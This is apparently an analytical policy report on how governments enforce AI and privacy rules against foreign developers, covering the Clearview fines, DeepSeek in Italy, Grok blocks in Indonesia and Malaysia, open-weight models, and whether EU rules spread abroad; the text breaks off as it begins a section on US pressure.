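Clearview collects photos of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links. The company claims to have more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

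The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers companies outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Regulators in five countries found that Clearview was breaking the law, and four of them fined it. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists the first three countries' fines, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* gives the Dutch one:

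- Italy fined it €20 million in February 2022.
- Greece fined it €20 million in July 2022.
- France fined it €20 million in October 2022 and another €5.2 million in May 2023, for ignoring an order to delete data.
- The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if it did not stop.

These fines add up to €95.7 million. By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of it, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. The company did not seem to have deleted Europeans' photos either. Its former chief executive had argued that deletion was impossible because nobody can tell from a photo whether a person is French.

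Greece's data protection authority sent notice of the fine to the foreign ministry, which passed it to the Greek consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. The tax office that would normally collect the money told Solomon that such fines are hard to collect when the company has no business in Greece or the EU and no agreement with the other country covers them. One Greek official said the authority had never expected to be paid and chose the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

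Italy has asked the US Federal Trade Commission to formally notify Clearview, and Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian regulator, hoped an American judge might then order the company to cooperate (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*). That seems optimistic, because a 2021 study for the EU's data protection board warned that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad.

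Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI* reports that, after the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer said the company had no customers or place of business in the EU. That is a weak defence, because the GDPR can apply without either. The officer also called the decision "unenforceable", which has been right so far.

Clearview has fought back in court only in the United Kingdom, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British law does cover Clearview, even though its customers are foreign police forces and government agencies (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). According to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge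 from 19 to 21 October 2026. It does not appear to have ruled by early December. If the ICO wins, it will still have to collect the fine from a company in New York.

A local office does not guarantee quick payment of fines either. Ireland's regulator, which supervises companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm each fine before the company owes it, and large companies can afford long appeals. But these companies have Irish subsidiaries with assets, so the state can collect if the courts uphold the fines.

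The Dutch regulator turned to people it could reach, warning that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect "hefty fines". It also began to examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Prosecutors do not have to act on it, but if they brought charges, the managers could risk arrest whenever they travelled to Europe, which might worry them more than a fine on the company.

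### DeepSeek's answer to Italy

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

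On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), rejects the company's argument because people in Italy were plainly using the service. It also objects that DeepSeek stored their data in China and had not appointed an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of foreign companies, much as the AI Act does.

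The order changed little. DeepSeek had already taken the app out of the stores, and the Garante found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. Reuters found that people who had already installed the app could still use it. There seem to be no published figures on whether Italian use fell. Removing the app must have kept some new users away, but anyone with a browser could find the website.

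The Garante then wrote to an association of internet providers. According to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the letter pointed out the violation but did not ask the providers to block the site, because no Italian law let the Garante do so. Italy does have such laws for illegal betting and pirated football broadcasts. The providers said they were open to discussion but did not block the site. The association did not include the largest providers, such as TIM and Fastweb.

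Agence Europe's *European digital regulators take aim at DeepSeek, Chinese artificial intelligence company* reports that four national authorities had looked into DeepSeek within weeks of the launch. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 and restored them in late April, after revising its privacy policy. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. EU law requires both companies to consider such a report, but not to agree with it.

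DeepSeek was more cooperative with a second Italian regulator. In April 2025 the competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about "hallucinations", false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. DeepSeek has no offices outside China, as AGCM (2025) notes in its decision. The company still attended a hearing and offered binding commitments, which included:

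- a permanent warning in Italian under the chat window;
- a full Italian translation of its terms of use, which AGCM described as the first version of the site for any one country;
- work on its models to reduce hallucinations.

AGCM closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law (AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026)).

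Cost probably explains part of the difference, since a warning and a translation are cheap, while meeting the Garante's objections could have meant moving Italian users' data out of China. DeepSeek may also have had more time to hire Italian lawyers, or have decided by the summer that Europe was worth some effort. A regulator that cannot seize a company's assets can still get small changes by asking, but probably not large ones.

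### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and said their replies relied too much on users to report bad images.

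Neither government needed xAI's help, because both already had legal powers to make internet providers block websites and had used them for years against pornography and gambling. Such a block typically works by making the provider's computers refuse to look up the site's address. Users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country, or by changing a setting on their device, but most don't.

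In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its promises.

Indonesia and Malaysia got what they wanted within a month, while Greece had waited years without result. But California's attorney general and British regulators opened investigations in the same week, and they could threaten xAI with much more than the loss of Indonesian users. The blocks probably added to the pressure, but it is hard to say how much. They did protect some people in the meantime, since fewer Indonesians and Malaysians could make the images, but they could not stop someone in Texas from making an image of an Indonesian woman.

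### Enforcement through intermediaries

Governments that cannot reach a foreign developer usually turn to the companies between it and its users. These companies have local staff, licences and bank accounts, so they tend to obey. The table lists what each can do.

| Intermediary | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | New downloads of an app | The website, and apps already on people's phones |
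| Internet providers | Most people's access to the website and app | VPN users, and services that other companies run on the same model |
| Banks and card companies | Subscriptions and other payments | Free services |
| Business customers | Use in companies, schools and public agencies | Private use |
| Cloud companies and model libraries | Renting or downloading a model from them | Copies that people already have |

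The government needs a law that lets it give these orders. Indonesia had one for websites and Italy's privacy regulator did not, and this difference affected the outcome more than the size of either country. Norway, for example, has forbidden its banks since 2010 to process payments to foreign gambling sites that lack a Norwegian licence. Its parliament could extend the ban to payments for AI subscriptions, but that would not have affected DeepSeek's chatbot, which was free.

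Agencies may also disagree about which of them has the power to regulate a service. When AGCM asked Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, for an opinion on DeepSeek, AGCOM replied that the chatbot worked as a search engine and so fell under the Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. AGCM's staff tested this by typing the Italian for "Hi, how are you?" into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song, while DeepSeek said it was well and asked how they were. AGCM concluded that DeepSeek was not simply a search engine.

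A regulator that wants a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities can threaten to have internet providers block the service, but the providers cannot run the tests. The result is either a changed product or no product, and the regulator learns very little about the model. Blocking also affects people who use the service harmlessly. When Indonesia blocked Grok, people who used it for help with homework lost access along with those who were making abusive images.

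### Open-weight models

These methods all assume that the developer, or somebody working with it, runs the model. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and most of the strongest ones are Chinese. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led other open-weight models in tests by Artificial Analysis, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. DeepSeek also publishes weights.

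Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours in June because it controlled every copy. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could take the files off its own page, but copies already downloaded would keep working, even offline. Moonshot cannot repair those copies, so anyone who finds a way around the model's safeguards can keep using that method. Users can also train the safeguards out of the model.

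Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 35 of them just to hold the model. A bank, a university or a well-funded criminal group can afford to rent that many. Most individuals would have to use a smaller model or pay a company that hosts the large one, and the government where that company is located could regulate it.

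The EU's AI Act covers developers who publish weights in Europe. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that these exceptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of the strongest open-weight models therefore have the same duties as Anthropic and OpenAI.

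DeepSeek's early models made the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk look less reliable. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier abilities with less compute. He added that the AI Office can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do. The office was watching DeepSeek closely over concerns that included military uses and government surveillance, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*.

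Designating a model is much easier than enforcing the duties that follow. The Commission can fine Moonshot, but it might be unable to collect the money, as with the Clearview fines. It can also order a recall, but that would not affect copies already downloaded. It would do better to approach Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main online library for open models and has a large office in Paris. If Hugging Face removed the model, cautious European companies might give up on it, but anyone determined to have it could download it from a Chinese site.

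### Regulating the companies that use the weights

A regulator has more power over local companies that use a downloaded model than over the model's foreign developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the local courts can deal with the company fairly easily, but Meta's legal responsibility is unsettled.

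The arrangement puts a lot of the burden on the company that knows less about the model. A start-up in Jakarta had no say over the training data and may not be able to find a flaw that Meta missed. But it decided to offer medical advice, and it can test the chatbot on medical questions, limit the topics it answers and buy insurance. Regulators already ask for such precautions from companies that sell products with foreign parts.

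The EU sometimes goes further and treats the local company as the model's developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU and a company builds the model into a product for sale there anyway. It can also happen when a company modifies a model heavily, normally by using more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Very few European companies could afford that for a model the size of Kimi K3, so most that adapt one will be responsible only for their own products.

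Some developers have used their licences to keep out of the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, does not allow companies based in the EU to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The licence deters law-abiding companies in the EU but does not stop anyone from downloading the files.

Downloading a model can also remove a regulator's objection to it. The Garante objected to the two Chinese companies that ran DeepSeek's chatbot and stored Italians' conversations in China. A hospital in Milan that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends nothing to China, so the order does not apply to it. The hospital must obey Italian privacy law and the Garante can inspect its servers, so the Garante has much more control over the data, though none over how DeepSeek trained the model.

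Regulating local companies does not help with users who hide. A regulator in Oslo can inspect a Norwegian company that offers Kimi to customers, but it is unlikely to find hackers who run the model on rented chips in another country. What those hackers can do with the model depends on its capabilities when its developer released it.

### Who decides what to publish

Before a model is published, the developer's home government has the most power over it because it can forbid the release. China could apply its technology export rules to Moonshot, as it did to TikTok's algorithm. American export rules generally don't cover published technology.

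Neither government has used this power much against open models, so developers mostly decide for themselves. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Governments outside China had no formal part in the decision to release it, although hackers put people in every country at risk.

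Governments outside a developer's home country can influence its next release if the developer wants something from them. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its models as well as releasing them for download, so a government could make those sales conditional on safety tests before publication. This condition would have no effect on a developer that only gives its models away.

The home government also has no control over what other people do with the weights. DeepSeek's R1 model, published in January 2025, avoided subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month Perplexity, an American company, had retrained it to answer questions about them and published its own version, R1 1776. China could enforce its censorship rules on DeepSeek but not on Perplexity, and it could not withdraw the new version, just as Italy could not withdraw the original.

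## Whether EU rules spread beyond Europe

Because DeepSeek made one R1 model for everyone, Chinese censorship rules affected users in Ohio and Milan. The European Union hopes its AI Act will spread in a similar way. When the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted the Act in 2024, it said the Act could "set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes this statement as self-congratulatory.

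Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels Effect in 2012. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to customers elsewhere without being legally required to, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law. If the AI Act had a strong de facto effect, people in Kenya would get models that had passed the EU's tests, even though Kenya has little leverage over the developers.

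### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions that a government must meet for its rules to spread through markets alone:

- It has a large consumer market, so few global companies can afford to stay out.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write detailed rules and enforce them.
- It chooses strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard will usually meet the laxer ones too.
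- It regulates targets that cannot move away. Investors can send their money to another country to escape a rule, but consumers mostly stay where they live.
- It regulates products that companies cannot easily split by region.

The first four conditions explain why a company obeys a rule in Europe, and the fifth explains why it would also obey that rule in Brazil. Bradford gives three reasons why it can be hard for a company to follow a rule only in Europe. It may be legally impossible, since two companies cannot merge in the United States and stay separate in Europe. It may be technically difficult, as when an online service cannot easily separate Europeans' data from everyone else's. It may also be more expensive, as when a factory could make two kinds of toy but one long production run is cheaper.

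EU rules can spread even if companies dislike them. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) writes that foreign companies would often prefer a different rule but adjust because losing the European market would cost them more. She later added that some companies want customers to associate them with European values. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) accuse her of mistaking obedience for approval, noting that Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid heavily for breaking EU privacy law. Their criticism fits her later remarks better than the 2014 article. The difference between obedience and approval matters because a company that follows a rule only to save money will stop applying it elsewhere when selling a separate European version becomes cheaper.

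### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turn the fifth condition into a comparison of profits. Suppose a company has already decided to stay in the EU and obey a new rule there. It will apply the rule everywhere if

D > L + V

where D is the yearly cost of running a second version for the rest of the world, L is the revenue the company would lose outside the EU by selling the European version there, and V is the extra cost of complying for customers outside the EU.

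The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion, of which 15% ($7.5 billion) comes from the EU and $42.5 billion comes from elsewhere.

If the EU made developers leave certain data about dangerous viruses out of training, a developer that wanted to keep the data for its other customers would have to train, test and maintain a second model, which might cost $2.5 billion a year. If it instead sold the European model everywhere, customers outside the EU would get a model slightly worse at biology, and the developer might lose 1% of its sales there.

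An EU rule might require a chatbot to interrupt long conversations to remind people that it is a machine. Some users would find this annoying, and a developer that showed the reminder everywhere might lose 0.5% of its sales outside the EU. But an app can easily check which country a user is in, so the developer could show the reminder only in the EU.

| Invented rule | Cost of two versions (D) | Revenue lost elsewhere (L) | Extra compliance cost (V) | Cheaper choice |
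|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave virus data out of training | $2,500 million | $425 million | $25 million | One version worldwide |
| Remind users that the chatbot is a machine | $10 million | $212 million | About zero | Reminder in the EU only |

The training rule would spread unless the European model cut the developer's sales outside Europe by almost 6%. The reminder would spread only if it cut those sales by less than about 0.025%. A label that nobody minded could meet that condition, and Siegmann and Anderljung think a company might keep such a label worldwide because removing it would look dishonest.

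Some rules about training are not expensive to follow in Europe alone. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish changes that require "early forking", where a developer has to build two versions from an early stage, from changes it can make near the end. The large pre-training run is the expensive early stage. Refining a finished model is much cheaper, and Perplexity refined R1 within a month. If our developer could produce its second model by refinement for $100 million, it would offer the European version only in Europe.

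The comparison also assumes that a product that complies with EU rules is legal everywhere else. If another government's rules conflicted with the EU's, the developer would need two versions to sell in both markets, whatever they cost.

### Documents, tests and copyright

Most of the AI Act's duties for model developers involve documents and tests, and researchers disagree about whether developers can handle these separately for each region. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both positions.

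Christoph argues that companies can limit their compliance to Europe more easily with AI rules than with privacy rules. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR and had no reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the models themselves.

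Iradukunda (2025) disagrees, arguing that the EU's code of practice becomes its signatories' baseline worldwide because its safety measures already apply to the model itself, which makes them too expensive to customise for each market.

Whether an EU rule spreads beyond Europe seems to depend on what it requires. A developer can give a technical manual to software companies in the EU and withhold it from those elsewhere. Safety tests are harder to confine to Europe, because if a test finds that the model helps people make weapons, the developer will probably fix the one model it offers to everyone. Protecting the model's weights from theft also benefits people outside Europe, since a stolen copy is equally dangerous wherever it was taken.

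Copyright is the clearest example of a rule that affects how models are trained. EU law lets publishers and other rights holders opt out of having their work mined for data, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. The Act's preamble says that this duty applies wherever the training takes place. If a German newspaper opts out, a developer that complies will exclude its articles from the training data of a model that it also sells in Texas.

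The preamble is a response to an old way around copyright law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how Google scanned books in the United States, where the law permitted it, and then showed short extracts to readers in Europe. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning. Without the preamble's instruction, developers could likewise train models in Virginia and sell them in Berlin. The EU's courts have yet to decide how far the instruction binds a developer that did all its copying abroad.

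### The other four conditions

The EU meets the market condition, but not by a wide margin. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at 15% or more. A large share makes a company more likely to stay in Europe, and it leaves fewer sales elsewhere that could suffer if the company sold its European version worldwide. The chip shortage weakens the condition because a company would lose less money by leaving.

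The EU's capacity to regulate AI is mixed. It was the first to write detailed rules for general-purpose models, and independent experts then turned those rules into a code of specific steps for developers. But the AI Office has few staff to check whether developers comply. Siegmann and Anderljung note that if the EU does not enforce a rule, companies may ignore it even in Europe, in which case it would not spread elsewhere.

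The EU has become less strict about AI since 2024. On 27 July 2026, a new EU regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, six days before they were due to apply. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, the rules will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* describes a separate Commission proposal that would make it easier for developers to train on Europeans' personal data.

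The EU's rules for general-purpose models are still stricter than those of most other countries, but California's SB 53 goes further on one point. It requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of models they use only internally, which the EU may have no power to demand.

The AI Act's duties depend on supplying customers in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters from Paris to London. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to take longer to bring products to Europe instead.

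### How the 2022 forecast has held up

When the AI Act was only a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would probably follow parts of it outside the EU and that other governments would probably adopt similar rules. They expected companies to do this most for high-risk systems such as medical devices and software that manages workers, because these products are sold across borders and changing them for one region can be expensive. They expected a weaker effect for credit scoring and government systems, which vary more between countries. Nobody can yet test their prediction about high-risk systems, because the rules for most of them have not taken effect.

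They thought there would be a de facto effect for some general-purpose models if the final Act covered them and if compliance required changes early in training. The Act does cover them, but it mostly requires documentation, testing and security, so the second condition holds only for some duties, such as copyright.

They were right that the US federal government would not adopt stricter rules than the EU. They thought the EU was more likely to influence individual states, especially California. California has since passed a frontier AI law, but its similarity to the EU's rules does not prove that the state copied them.

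They also thought Beijing would struggle to spread its rules through companies because firms already made separate products for the Chinese market, though they allowed that Chinese exports might spread them. R1 is a weak example of such an export, because others could remove its censorship cheaply.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed what almost 3,000 companies say about their use of AI. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States, and treats this as a sign of revival. This is weak evidence that the Act's rules are spreading, because an American company that sells in Germany has to comply there and would mention the Act in its reports even if it did nothing differently in the United States.

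The GDPR provides better evidence because researchers looked at what companies offered people outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study that found 58% of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to move it to another service. Nobody appears to have done a similar count for the AI Act.

### Who signed the code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

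Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It had publicly called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign at all, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list either.

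*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories to the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gives developers a good reason to sign even if they don't plan to change what they do outside Europe.

xAI's partial signature is roughly what the two-version comparison would predict. The copyright chapter affects the data that goes into a model, which is expensive to split, so a company that wants to use more data elsewhere has the most to lose from it. The safety chapter asked for work that frontier developers were partly doing anyway. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google had theirs before the code existed.

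This makes it hard to say who influenced whom. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers to enforce the rules took effect, OpenAI explained how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI may have changed its practices to fit the code, or the code's drafters may have started from practices that OpenAI and its competitors already had. A safety measure that no developer used before July 2025 and that signatories now apply worldwide would be good evidence that the code changed what companies do.

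The EU also has a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Labelling concerns far more companies than frontier models do, and it is cheaper. But labels are a product feature, so a company can sign the code and still leave them off outside the EU.

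### Features and models withheld from Europe

Some companies have responded to EU rules by delaying products in Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its new AI features, from EU customers because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

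Meta released its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025, where it had fewer functions at first. Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts. In July 2024 Meta also said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and it later kept that restriction in its licence for Llama 4.

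These disputes were mostly about competition and privacy law, and the AI Act's rules for models did not yet apply. But the disputes show how easily a company can split software by region. Apple can tell where a phone's owner lives and turn a feature off for Europeans, so Americans got the feature without any European conditions.

Delaying a release in Europe costs some AI companies more than others. Apple's AI features came free with the iPhone, and Europeans kept buying iPhones without them. Meta's assistant was also free. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they would lose European revenue from the first day of a delay. This may be part of why they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Meta did not.

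Delays do not prove that the Brussels Effect has failed, since both companies eventually launched in Europe and may have changed their products in the meantime. But delays disadvantage Europeans, and the EU cannot spread its rules through a product that nobody sells in Europe.

### South Korea's law

De jure spread can happen when a government copies an EU law because it seems well made, or because the EU promotes it in international talks or makes it a condition of trade. Companies that already comply may also lobby their own government to impose the same rule on their local competitors. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU scheme, on environmental management, for which researchers had demonstrated spread through such lobbying.

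South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, appears to be the law most similar to the EU's AI Act among advanced economies. It requires companies to tell people when a product or service uses generative AI and puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as health care and loan decisions. Developers that use at least 10^26 calculations to train a model must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life.

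Foreign companies with no address in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they have yearly revenue above 1 trillion won (about $700 million), yearly revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or more than a million daily users in the country. The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf, for example by filing its safety reports.

The Korean law resembles the EU's, but the differences are just as important. It bans no uses of AI, and much of it is about supporting the industry. Its compute threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

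The rule on representatives likely reflects European influence, but that influence probably came partly through older privacy law, not only through the AI Act. South Korea has required large foreign internet companies to appoint a local privacy representative since 2019, the year after the GDPR introduced a similar duty.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues made the broadest comparison of AI laws outside the two main producer countries. They chose 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. The list runs from Japan, India and Brazil to Kenya, Peru and Switzerland, and it includes South Korea and the EU. Five researchers read the original legal texts in June and July 2026, and recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas:

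- assessing risks to a whole sector or society;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

They also recorded when a full search found nothing, which most AI law trackers do not. They left out military rules, court judgments and most voluntary promises by companies.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 had provisions in all four. Only five had more than one provision in every area. Binding law contained 22% of the provisions, and most of the rest were in guidance, strategies and proposals. Bans targeted uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models, and even South Korea's safety rules did not count as one.

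The Brussels Effect looks weaker in these counts than a list of laws would suggest. Governments have adopted the EU's terms much more readily than its duties. The sample also slightly overstates the EU's influence, because it includes the EU, France and Germany, so only 17 of the 20 could have copied the AI Act from outside the EU.

Even the similarities may have sources other than the AI Act. Sixteen of the 20 belong to a group that supports the Hiroshima Process, a set of international principles for advanced AI that the G7 countries launched in 2023. Two governments that started from those principles would end up with similar provisions even if neither had read the AI Act. The study is a working paper that used AI models to extract much of its data, so the exact percentages may change, but small errors would hardly affect the gap between the EU and the rest on evaluation.

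Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the EU should be concerned even if other countries copy the AI Act. The Act follows the model of EU product safety law, which treats an AI system somewhat like a toy or a lift that has to meet a standard before sale. They think this gives limited protection to fundamental rights, so a country that copied the Act could adopt its procedures without the values the EU says it wants to spread. They add that the EU made this more likely by pressing for a similar approach in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In a later chapter, *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) expects the Act to have limited reach as a global standard.

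### Requirements that travel by contract

EU rules can also reach a foreign company through its customers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how this might work for banks and technology companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt.

If a company in Nairobi calculates credit scores for a bank in Germany, the AI Act may apply to it directly, because someone in the EU uses its system's output. Even if the Act does not apply, the bank needs evidence for its own regulator. The bank can ask about data and testing in its purchasing forms, and require audits, incident reports and compensation for losses in the contract. The Kenyan company loses the customer if it refuses.

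This route avoids the problem that Greece and Italy could not solve in the Clearview case. No European official has to collect a fine in Nairobi, because the bank can stop paying the Kenyan company. But this works only on companies that want European business, and the contract does not require the company to run the same tests on a system it sells to a bank in Mombasa.

The burden can also fall on the company least able to handle it. If the Kenyan company built its product on a European supplier's model, it may have to ask for information that the supplier treats as secret. Okoro and Radeljić recommend that EU customers keep their demands proportionate and that the AI Office publish guidance for companies outside the EU.

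The study draws on laws and documents and applies the same business scenarios to each of the four countries. It includes no survey of companies, so it explains how requirements could spread but provides little evidence of how often they do. It also treats the high-risk rules as having taken effect in August 2026, but those rules do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Until then, a German bank will be preparing for duties it does not yet have and may ask less of its suppliers.

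### Whether competing governments will converge

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that any government's AI rules will become the world's rules. They describe regulation as a game with several rounds. A government regulates a technology at home, and companies comply, withdraw, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad, as the United States did with the CLOUD Act.

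Other governments also act strategically, and some gain when companies evade regulation. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and got jobs and exports while some of the harm fell on other EU countries. Governments also see AI as a contest in which one country's lead is another's loss. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect a fragmented world with occasional cooperation. They think some countries may even accept worse AI models at home to gain an advantage over rivals.

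There are signs of this competition. After leaving the EU, Britain adopted a "pro-innovation" approach, with existing regulators supervising uses of AI and no new rules for developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so when the paper was written. In September 2026 President Trump agreed a pact that leaves technology companies to police themselves, according to Euronews (*Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Governments that find the EU's approach too burdensome can now copy the American one.

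Bradford answered an older version of this argument, that trade makes countries compete by lowering their standards. She found that businesses had mostly not fled to places with lax pollution rules or low taxes, as people had feared, and that trade had often pushed standards up. The Brussels Effect also works without agreement between governments. If a company has to follow the strictest rule in one large market and cannot split its product, lax rules elsewhere make no difference to it.

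Bradford's reply works well against the threat that companies will move, since a London developer must still follow the AI Act when it sells in France, despite Britain's lighter rules. It works less well against companies that sell a separate version in Britain, which costs little when only product features and documents differ. Few governments have copied the EU's binding duties, which suggests that Lancieri and colleagues are mostly right about governments. Bradford may still be right about a few expensive decisions that developers make once for the whole world, such as what to leave out of the training data.

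In *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, Kamath and Teevan suggest that the EU should rely less on its market and develop common standards with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan. A shared standard would make it less profitable to sell a second version elsewhere, because fewer customers would be left to buy it. If India, Brazil and Japan provided another 15% of our hypothetical developer's revenue, a second model for everyone else would still cost $2.5 billion to make, but the sales available to cover that cost would fall from $42.5 billion to $35 billion.

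## Pressure from home governments against foreign regulation

European rules change what developers do only if the European Commission is willing to enforce them, and since early 2025 the US government has tried to discourage enforcement. It can impose tariffs on European steel, refuse visas to European officials, and warn American companies that complying with a foreign rule may violate American law.

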